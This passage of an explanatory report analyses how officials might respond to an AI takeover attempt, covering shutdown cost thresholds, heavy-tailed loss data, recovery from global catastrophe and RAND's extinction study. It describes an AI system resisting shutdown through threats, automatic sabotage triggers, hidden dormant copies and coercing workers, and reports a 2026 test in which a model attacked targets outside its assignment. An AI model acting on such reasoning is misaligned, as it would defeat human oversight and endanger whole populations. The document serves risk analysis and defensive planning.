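Waiting for proof avoids some false alarms, but the AI system may spread so far in the meantime that only a much wider shutdown can stop it.

Suppose stopping AI data centres for five days costs $10 billion. If officials wait and the threat is real, they will have to shut down the global internet for five days, at a cost of $200 billion. Acting early is cheaper on average if the chance of a real threat is above 5%:

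$10 billion ÷ $200 billion = 5%

But early action may fail if the AI system has already spread beyond the data centres. If early action works only half the time, officials would still face a 50% chance of needing the wider shutdown in a real attack, and the threshold would rise to 10%. This example leaves out any damage the AI system does while officials wait. Including that damage would lower the threshold.

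A 5% threshold would be hard to sustain politically. If officials acted on 20 alerts that each had a 5% chance of being real, about 19 would be false alarms. At $10 billion each, the 20 shutdowns would cost as much as the single $200 billion global shutdown they were meant to avoid. But people would see a long series of expensive mistakes, and companies might start to resist the orders.

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials use a class of response only when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would cause. This rule prevents an overreaction to a small incident, but it could delay the response to a fast-growing one. Suppose an attack has done $25 billion of damage, the total doubles every day, and stopping it would require a $200 billion shutdown. If officials act immediately, the total cost will be $225 billion, but if they wait three days, until the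 damage reaches $200 billion, it will be $400 billion. Officials should compare the cost of a shutdown with the future damage it would prevent, although future damage is much harder to estimate than the damage so far.

For Class 2, Gruetzemacher wants extremely strong evidence and approval at the highest political level. He accepts that officials may not get such evidence quickly, which is a reason to prepare cheaper options in advance. If data centres could switch off AI chips without interrupting hospitals and payment systems, the $10 billion shutdown in the example might cost $4 billion, and officials could justify acting on a 2% chance instead of 5%. Stocks of food and medicine would likewise reduce the cost of wider shutdowns. Gruetzemacher adds that an AI system might be less likely to attempt a takeover if it knew that people could afford to shut it down.

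## Can past disasters set a ceiling on a deliberate attack by AI?

Officials who have to guess how much damage an attack could still do will probably start from the worst events on record, but those events don't set a reliable ceiling. Losses from cyber incidents and epidemics are what statisticians call heavy-tailed. Most of these events do little damage, a few do an enormous amount, and the largest can do more than all the others combined. Past records are a better guide to the maximum for something like human height, where the tallest person in a crowd of 1,000 barely changes the average and nobody will ever be ten times as tall as the previous record holder.

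*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death alone accounts for roughly two-fifths of the deaths on the list.

### Why the average may not settle

The simplest heavy-tailed model is a power law:

share of events with a loss of at least x = (u ÷ x)^b

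Here u is the smallest loss the model covers, and b is the tail exponent. A smaller b makes very large losses more common. If b is 0.7, losses ten times as large are only five times as rare. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 invented losses of at least $1 million each.

| Size of loss | Events, b = 0.7 | Total loss, b = 0.7 | Events, b = 1.5 | Total loss, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1–10 million | 800 | $2.3 billion | 968 | $2.1 billion |
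| $10–100 million | 160 | $4.6 billion | 31 | $0.6 billion |
| $100 million–1 billion | 32 | $9.2 billion | 1 | $0.2 billion |
| $1–10 billion | 6 | $18 billion | 0.03 | $0.06 billion |
| $10–100 billion | 1.3 | $37 billion | 0.001 | $0.02 billion |

When b is 1.5, small losses make up most of the total. When b is 0.7, each row adds about twice as much as the row above it, and the rows could continue forever. The theoretical average is infinite whenever b is 1 or less.

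Any real set of losses still has an average, but that average tends to rise as the data accumulate. With b at 0.7, the largest of 1,000 losses would typically be around $19 billion, and the largest of 10,000 around $520 billion. The average of the larger set would typically be about 2.7 times that of the smaller one. An analyst could not see this rise coming from the first 1,000 losses alone.

### Fitted tails for cyber losses and epidemics

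*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) studied 956 incidents, mostly in the United States, in which organisations lost people's personal data. For incidents that exposed at least 70,000 identities, it found a b of about 0.7. The pattern was similar for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions. However, the study counted identities rather than dollars, and many people whose data leaks never lose money.

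*Modelling and Management of Cyber Risk* (Eling and Wirfs, 2015) used financial losses instead. It analysed 994 cyber incidents found in a database of about 22,000 business losses. None of the five standard distributions it tested fitted the losses on its own. The best fit combined an ordinary distribution for smaller losses with a heavy-tailed one for losses above a threshold. *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?* (Eling and Wirfs, 2019) calls the two groups "cyber risks of daily life" and "extreme cyber risks". A company's routine losses may therefore be a poor guide to its worst possible loss.

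*Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) estimated b for several types of cyber incident and mostly found values below 1. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) found a similar value in records of 395 disease outbreaks between 1600 and 1945.

| Study | What it measured | b | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per incident | 0.7 | 0.6–0.8 |
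| Eling and colleagues, first database | Dollars lost to malicious acts | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Eling and colleagues, second database | Dollars lost to malicious acts | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths per epidemic | 0.62 | Roughly 0.4–1.7 |
| Marani and colleagues | Deaths per year as a share of world population | 0.71 | None given for b |

Three of the ranges include values above 1, so the average could be finite. The dollar estimates also rest on few cases. The first database contains over 111,000 incidents, but only 5,789 had a known financial loss, and the estimate for malicious acts uses the 87 largest. Contrary to most of these fits, *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) finds that the average cyber loss is finite.

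The epidemic data are just as open to dispute. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, fitted a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail but a finite average, to the same 72 epidemics. He simulated 72 epidemics from it, and the results looked just like the real ones. The simple power law did as well as the log-normal only for the 21 largest epidemics, which each killed more than about 350,000 people. Twenty-one events are too few to establish how likely an even larger one is.

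The choice of distribution matters most for events larger than any on record, where there are no data to show which distribution fits better. Under either one, a future event could break the record, and more frequent attacks make that more likely. Eling and colleagues found that the number of malicious incidents had grown exponentially over two decades, with no clear change in their severity. If b is 0.9, ten times as many incidents will typically produce a record loss about 13 times as large.

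### Limits set by population and wealth

A disease can't kill more people than are alive, and an attack can't destroy more wealth than exists. Losses therefore have an upper limit, which makes their true average finite. Cirillo and Taleb set the limit for epidemics at 7.7 billion deaths, the world population in 2020. They estimated that epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths should kill 20.1 million people on average, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. The estimate is higher because it accounts for very large epidemics that could happen but haven't.

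A very high limit on losses makes the average loss finite but still hard to estimate, because the average depends on the limit. Any estimate of the average therefore requires a justification for the limit. In the example with b at 0.7, the average loss would be about $100 million if no loss could exceed $100 billion, and over $800 million if the limit were $100 trillion.

Limits on the damage to a single target are more useful. A university can't leak more records than it holds, and Maillart and Sornette found that the largest data losses were about 20 times as big for organisations with ten times as many employees. But an attack on a software supplier can reach thousands of organisations, and the limit for each is a poor guide to their combined loss.

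Marani and colleagues avoided the population limit by dividing deaths by the length of the epidemic. A disease that killed 20% of humanity in a month would have an annual rate of 240%, so their measure has no natural maximum. They estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 flu should now occur about once every 400 years, or once every 127 years if new diseases emerge three times as often. These frequencies are for unplanned epidemics, so they don't limit how soon an attacker able to cause one deliberately could do so.

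### Why an attack could do more damage than the record suggests

*Cyber Risk* (Lopez, Denuit and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, suggests that accidental cloud outages offer clues about the consequences of an attack on a cloud provider. It also describes insurers' fear of a "cyber hurricane", an event that hits a large share of their customers at once. But accidents are an incomplete guide to attacks, because an attacker can choose how to cause damage.

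An attacker can choose where to strike. Suppose a power grid has 100 substations and collapses only if three particular ones fail together. A storm that disabled three substations at random would hit exactly those three about once in 162,000 storms. An attacker who had studied the grid could aim for them every time. The grid could therefore go through centuries of storms without ever suffering the collapse that such an attack would cause.

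An attacker can also strike several systems at once, which matters because the same people often have to repair them. Suppose an attack damages 20 electrical sites in one region. Crews repair four sites by the end of each day, and each broken site costs $10 million a day.

| Situation | Days until the last repair | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One region attacked | 5 | $600 million |
| Two regions attacked months apart | 5 each | $1.2 billion |
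| Two regions attacked together, sharing the same crews | 10 | $2.2 billion |
| The same, with the attacker halving the speed of repairs | 20 | $4.2 billion |

The joint attack damages the same number of sites as two separate ones but costs $1 billion more, entirely because sites wait longer for repairs. All these figures are invented. Real crews would fix the most valuable sites first, and other regions would send help if they could spare anyone.

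Attackers have interfered with repairs before. During the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, they flooded a power company's phone lines with calls, which made it harder for customers to report outages. An AI system could keep interfering in such ways until responders contained it.

Simultaneous attacks don't always do more damage than separate ones. A shop that has already closed because of a blackout loses nothing more when its card machine fails. Whether the joint loss is larger or smaller than the sum of the separate losses depends on how much the victims overlap and how much the repairs compete for the same staff and parts. Historical records contain few cases of an attacker deliberately causing several large failures at once, so we can't settle that question from them.

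### Why an attack could do less

Loss databases mostly contain attacks that worked. The second database that Eling and colleagues used includes only losses above $100,000. Maillart and Sornette point out that their data included almost none of the small thefts that resulted when criminals compromised huge numbers of home computers. A power law fitted to large losses describes how bad an incident gets once it is serious. Applying it to every attempted attack would greatly exaggerate the expected damage.

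Attacks often go wrong, as the intrusion into the Saudi plant's safety system did when it shut the plant down. An attack that needs five separate steps, each with an 80% chance of working, succeeds only about a third of the time. Differences between companies' equipment also make attacks harder. An AI system might adapt to them faster than human attackers, but more activity also gives defenders more to notice.

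Defenders can also use AI to search their own software for flaws before attackers find them, and Hugging Face used an AI model to analyse the July 2026 break-in. But attackers may have the advantage for a while, because defenders have to repair and test live systems without interrupting them, and many owners of old industrial equipment can't install fixes quickly.

### Would an AI destroy what it needs?

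An AI system that depends on power stations, chip factories and human workers has a reason to spare them until it can support itself. It could try to learn every job in its supply chain, but AI Impacts argues that it would have to practise to be sure of its skills. People would notice an AI system making chips or running its own power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Capable robots wouldn't be enough, since most people have working hands and still need training for skilled work.

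The system could instead persuade or force human specialists to work for it. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, because the system would need the cooperation of the relevant people all over the world, rather than a small group of its choice. A reader's comment objects that the post overlooks partial solutions, which an AI system would look for. This criticism is fair, because the system would only have to replace the parts of the economy that it depends on to keep running.

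The strength of the restraint depends on how far ahead the system plans. A data centre without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out. A shortage of new chips takes much longer to matter. If chips last six years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them will still work three years after the last delivery. A system planning only a few months ahead would therefore have a strong reason to protect its power supply but only a weak reason to protect chip factories.

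Dependence also gives the system a reason to spare only what it needs. It could leave its own data centres running while it attacked hospitals, banks or another country's grid. A pandemic would be harder to aim, since a disease that killed a tenth of the population would probably kill many of the engineers the system relied on. The argument is therefore better evidence against the indiscriminate destruction of whole societies than against regional disasters with very high death tolls.

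Restraint may also disappear when the system is losing. In an invented example, a system early in a takeover attempt has a 40% chance of surviving if it leaves the grid alone and a 10% chance if it damages the grid. If it wants to survive, it will leave the grid alone. Later, responders have found most of its copies, and its chance has fallen to 2%. Damaging the grid would now slow the responders and raise that chance to 5%, so the same goal gives the system a reason to attack. Restraint early in an attempt would therefore be weak evidence of restraint at the end.

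A system that was certain to lose would gain nothing from sparing the grid, but it would still need a motive to destroy it, such as helping copies of itself elsewhere or pursuing a goal that the destruction served. AI Impacts acknowledges that some humans kill others and then themselves, so an AI system might do the same. It also acknowledges that its argument doesn't apply to a system without long-term goals, although such a system would have less reason to seek power.

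Threats complicate the argument further. A system could threaten to cut off a country's electricity without wanting to do it, because the threat is useful only while the electricity is still on. Governments might not believe the threat if they knew that a blackout would also destroy the system. The system could make the threat more convincing by attacking a place it didn't need, or by arranging for the damage to follow automatically if anyone shut it down.

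Either choice could cause great harm even if the system would have preferred to avoid it, because a government might treat the threat as a bluff or the automatic arrangement might go off by mistake. A system's dependence on infrastructure therefore makes some kinds of destruction less likely, but it doesn't limit how much damage a failed attempt could do.

### What tests of AI systems in 2026 add

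Tests show that some AI systems can already carry out parts of a serious cyberattack. In September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%.

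Also in September, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. It had first treated a new model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. The designation is OpenAI's own judgement and triggers stronger precautions. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

The evidence on biology is older and weaker. The research organisation Active Site tested in a randomised trial whether AI models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory work. The number who completed the full set of tasks did not differ significantly between novices with AI and those with only the internet. Later models may help more, but no comparable trial has tested them.

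None of these results converts directly into deaths or dollars. A rough calculation of the damage would need three numbers:

expected damage = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × average damage per success

A test measures only the chance of success under the test's conditions. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was more than four times its predecessor's, but that doesn't mean it would do four times as much damage. Real networks may have staff who notice an intrusion and cut it off, or backups that make the damage cheap to repair. Even the agents that broke into a real company, Hugging Face, did little lasting harm. In biology, a novice who completes a laboratory exercise hasn't made a disease that spreads between people.

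Tests can also understate the danger. A real attacker may have more time than a test allows, and it can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 29.2% chance of success, would give an 82% chance of at least one success. Real attempts probably wouldn't be independent, though, because a defence that stops one may stop the others too.

The average damage per success is the hardest number to estimate because of the heavy tail. When b is 0.7 in the earlier table, more than half of the expected loss comes from about one incident in a thousand. Testers could measure a model's success rate precisely and still have no data on the rare success that would account for most of the damage.

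## What separates a severe disaster from an unrecoverable one?

The rare attacks that account for most of the expected damage might also be the ones people never recover from. Researchers have drawn the line between a disaster and something worse at a certain number of deaths, the collapse of industry and government, a permanent loss of human control, or extinction.

### Where researchers draw the line

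A death toll is the simplest dividing line, but thresholds based on deaths or economic damage measure a disaster's size, not whether people can recover from it. Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed calling a disaster a global catastrophe if it killed 10 million people or caused $10 trillion in damage, according to *Extinction of the human species*. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, sets its threshold at 10% of the world's population, or about 820 million people today. COVID-19 passed both of Bostrom and Ćirković's thresholds, but would have had to kill about 37 times as many people to pass the foundation's.

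Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the Forethought Foundation, sets the threshold at the collapse of civilisation, which she defines as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, water, power, transport and effective government, failing at once for more than six months. Such a collapse could still be temporary.

Other definitions depend on whether the loss is permanent. In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition. His three main types of existential catastrophe are extinction, a collapse that people never recover from, and a permanent dystopia, according to *Human extinction*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at very roughly one in six, according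 to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020).

Gruetzemacher distinguishes disasters where recovering control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible, and notes that the impossible cases don't always end in extinction. People could instead be stuck indefinitely in conditions ranging from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

How much worse extinction would be than near-extinction is partly a moral question. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that extinction would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99% of humanity, because no future generations would live (80,000 Hours, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*). *Democratising Risk* argues that abstract definitions often hide such moral assumptions, and recommends studying catastrophe and extinction separately from the ethics of human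 existence.

### When the lines disagree

| Invented outcome | Over 10% of people die | Industry collapses worldwide | Control lost for good | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills 10,000 people, takes power and never gives it up | No | No | Yes | No |
| A pandemic kills 3 billion people, and the survivors rebuild within a century | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A war kills 99% of people, and the survivors never rebuild industry | Yes | Yes | Debatable | No |
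| A disease kills everyone after responders stop the AI system that released it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the survivors have permanently lost most of their power to shape their future, even though no AI system rules them. Ord would count this as an existential catastrophe, and it is reasonable to call it unrecoverable.

The first row has a smaller historical parallel. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) points out that the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people in 1940. That is about 0.01% of the population. Including everyone else who died in the five-day invasion, the share is still below 0.1%.

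The Dutch regained control of their country five years later, but only because Allied armies drove the Germans out. If an AI system controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to drive it out.

### Enough survivors

Rodriguez estimates that repopulating the world would take a minimum of 100 to 1,000 people, with a reasonable balance of the sexes. A catastrophe that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000. She guesses that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000, or at a higher number if the catastrophe has also damaged the climate.

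Her main reason for optimism is that survivors would live in many separate groups, and all of them would have to fail:

chance of extinction = (chance that one group dies out)^(number of groups)

Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out.

| People in each group | Number of groups | Chance that every group dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 800 | About 1 in 3,000 |
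| 100,000 | 80 | 45% |
| 1 million | 8 | 92% |

Rodriguez thinks 99% is far too pessimistic for the larger groups, because nearly all of 100,000 people would have to fail to feed themselves or have children.

The formula assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and she acknowledges that any connection between them would make extinction more likely. A drought in one region wouldn't affect survivors on another continent, but a disease or a hostile AI system might reach every group. If there were a 5% chance of an event that killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, however many groups there were.

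### Food without normal industry

Survivors could live on what was left in shops and warehouses. Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would last a reduced population one to ten years, which would give people time to learn to farm.

Many survivors would already know how to grow their own food. She estimates that between 1 and 2 billion people depend on subsistence farming. If half of humanity died and only a tenth of the surviving subsistence farmers could keep working their land, more than 50 million people could still feed themselves. City dwellers would find this harder. Over 100 members of the Franklin expedition, though fit and well equipped, died in the Arctic in the 1840s because they lacked the hunting skills of the Inuit who lived there.

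Much of the research on feeding people after a global disaster comes from the non-profit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (2023), Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues modelled a worldwide loss of electricity and industry. They compared yields in places that use different amounts of fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, and used the differences to predict yields without modern supplies.

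Moersdorf and colleagues predict that yields of the main crops would fall by 15–37% in the first year, while farmers rationed their stocks of fertiliser, pesticide and fuel, and by 35–48% once those stocks ran out. Parts of Europe, Asia and the Americas could eventually lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose less. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* also finds the biggest losses where yields are highest. Moersdorf and colleagues probably underestimate the losses, because they had no suitable data on improved crop varieties.

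In 2013, Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that people eat only about 55% of the world's crop calories directly, while most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. Even the reduced harvests could therefore, in theory, supply roughly the calories that people now get directly from crops. But delivering the food would again be harder, and countries with a surplus would have to share it.

*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers the opposite disaster, in which farming fails but industry survives. It finds that the United States could probably build enough factories to make food without farms before its reserves ran out, even if the disaster came without warning at the worst time of year. The United States is among the best-placed countries, so others might not manage it.

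*Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to maintain the food supply after a disaster that disables either farming or industry. But Moersdorf and colleagues note that most alternatives to normal farming depend on industry. These alternatives include sugar made from wood and protein from microbes that feed on natural gas. Losing farms and factories together would therefore be much worse than losing either one, because each is the main substitute for the other.

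### Knowledge and resources

In a draft from 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez estimated how long hunter-gatherers would take to rebuild a technological society. Farming began independently in several parts of the world after the last ice age, so she expects people would develop it again if the climate allowed. An industrial revolution has happened only once, perhaps because it requires rare conditions, or perhaps only because the first one spread before another could start.

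She guessed that the conditions for industry arise about once in 10,000 years, or once in 90,000 on a pessimistic view. Books, tools and the survivors' memories would make the second attempt 3 to 90 times faster. That gives 100–3,700 years, or 1,000–33,000 on the pessimistic view. She then assumed that only a natural disaster could stop humanity from recovering, and put the annual chance of extinction from one at 1 in 870,000:

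chance of recovery = (1 − 1/870,000)^(years needed)

The result is 99.99% for 100 years and about 96% for 33,000 years, close to her published range of 97–99.99%. If the survivors lost so much knowledge that they needed 250,000 years, as the first humans did, the result would be 75%.

The formula treats recovery as certain as long as people survive for long enough, so it rules out by assumption the outcome Rodriguez was trying to assess, permanent stagnation. When she published the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts of it were probably wrong. She also said she now considered stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming difficult for millennia.

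Depleted resources are another reason for doubt. Coal near the surface powered the first industrial revolution, and people have already burned much of it. Survivors could reuse metal from old cars and buildings, but *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* suggests that each civilisation uses up the easiest resources and leaves many of them unrecoverable. Each collapse might therefore be harder to recover from than the last. If people had a 90% chance of recovering from each of five collapses, they would have a 59% chance of recovering from all five. If the chance fell by ten percentage points each time, from 90% to 50%, the overall chance would be 15%.

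### Working institutions

People also need institutions to organise rebuilding. Ladish (2020) argues in *Update on civilizational collapse research* that governments matter more for recovery than archives of knowledge, because individuals lack the resources and infrastructure to rebuild on their own.

A society might recover its technology under a much worse government. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks extinction and permanent collapse are both unlikely but possible after a catastrophe. He is more concerned about which political systems would dominate the recovered world. The philosopher William MacAskill expects that people would be less cooperative and trusting afterward, and that the world would be less democratic, since democracy is more common today than it has been for most of history.

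*Would democracy and good values recover* disputes this. It says democracies would probably survive a nuclear winter better than other countries, and it counts about four independent origins of democracy among 74 historical civilisations. An AI model compiled the data, which the post calls weak evidence. The post accepts that even a temporary decline in values could matter forever if it happened while people were building a very powerful AI system, which might make the worse values permanent.

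### An AI system that survives

Most research on recovery assumes that nobody is trying to stop the survivors from rebuilding. Gruetzemacher says that people can begin to recover once they have contained an AI system, but that recovery will be much easier if no dormant copies of it remain.

A very deep collapse might destroy dormant copies of the AI by accident. Without power and spare parts, the AI's computers would stop, and most stored copies would probably become unreadable within decades. A hidden copy is more dangerous when a society recovers quickly, because the copy would still be intact when the power came back.

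Gruetzemacher proposes safeguards that would make some otherwise impossible recoveries possible, though extremely costly. For example, robots could have a hardware check that requires regular authorisation from facilities humans control, and power stations could have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass over a network. These safeguards might hold even against a system far more intelligent than people, because they depend on physical and mathematical limits. But governments would have to install them before an attempt began, and he acknowledges that many would do little good unless countries around the world adopted them.

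### What past recoveries show

The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and damaged or destroyed 90% of the buildings. Water pumps and some trains were running again within days, and the population returned to its earlier level in about a decade. But undamaged parts of Japan could send workers and supplies, and the knowledge needed to rebuild survived elsewhere. Recoveries like this are therefore weak evidence of how well people could recover from a disaster that hit every region at once.

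The Black Death is better evidence about recovery, because Europe had no help from an unaffected continent. Its population took about two centuries to recover, and technological progress continued. However, most Europeans already grew food by hand, and the plague left their tools, animals and buildings intact. A modern city would lose far more if its trade and electricity stopped.

Recovery can also be extremely slow. The city of Rome didn't surpass its ancient peak population until the 1930s, about 1,400 years after its decline in the fifth century. Other societies never recovered. Humanity as a whole always has, but that offers only limited reassurance, since nobody would be alive to record human extinction. No known collapse has killed more than a fifth of the world's population, so there is no precedent for recovery from a global loss of 90%.

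### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND looked for a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, trying to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe one. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't estimate a probability. Vermeer explains in Scientific American that they didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction. They examined three threats commonly regarded as existential.

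| Route | Main obstacle | RAND's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | People are too numerous and dispersed, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
| Engineered pathogens | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI found a way to kill them too | Possible, but RAND couldn't tell how likely |
| Very powerful greenhouse gases | Someone would have to make enormous quantities without being stopped | A true extinction threat, though the role of AI is unclear |

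The third route came closest to disproving the hypothesis. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers called it a "potential falsification". They also warned that an attacker could combine methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

The researchers concluded that, in every scenario, an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people and hide its actions, and the ability to keep running without human maintenance.

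The Existential Risk Observatory objects that a system far more intelligent than people wouldn't be limited to the three methods RAND thought of. It also argues that the system could take control first, with few deaths, and then have unlimited time to cause extinction. A reader replied in a comment that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of killing everyone. The study is useful evidence about how hard it would be to kill everyone by the methods it examined, but it doesn't show that taking permanent control would be equally hard.

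### When stopping the AI isn't enough

An AI system that responders have stopped can't hunt down isolated communities. Extinction would then be less likely, because something already under way would have to reach everyone without the system's help. A pathogen might do this, but remote islands could close their borders. Greenhouse gases would depend less on the system's continued action because they can stay in the atmosphere for centuries, although stopping production early would limit the warming.

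Nuclear war could also follow an attack if a government blamed the wrong country, and it could continue after the AI system was gone. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. That would leave around 3 billion survivors, far more than are needed to repopulate the world. Based on Rodriguez's estimates, humanity would probably recover, but a second disaster or a permanent dictatorship could prevent it.

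The response to the attack could also do permanent harm. Shutting off electricity worldwide for a long time could cause the collapse it was meant to prevent. Governments might take emergency powers and never give them up. Gruetzemacher argues that a recovery is inadequate if it restores infrastructure but concentrates power or removes future options. Past dictatorships have ended, so a permanent one would probably need something new, such as AI systems that could enforce its rule indefinitely.

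If the AI system was destroyed but humanity never recovered from such an attack, the attempt would belong in a separate category from failed and successful takeovers, because both sides would have lost and no AI system would hold power. Responders might confirm within weeks that an AI system had stopped, but if a pandemic was still spreading or a nuclear winter had begun, it could take years to find out whether the attempt had failed.
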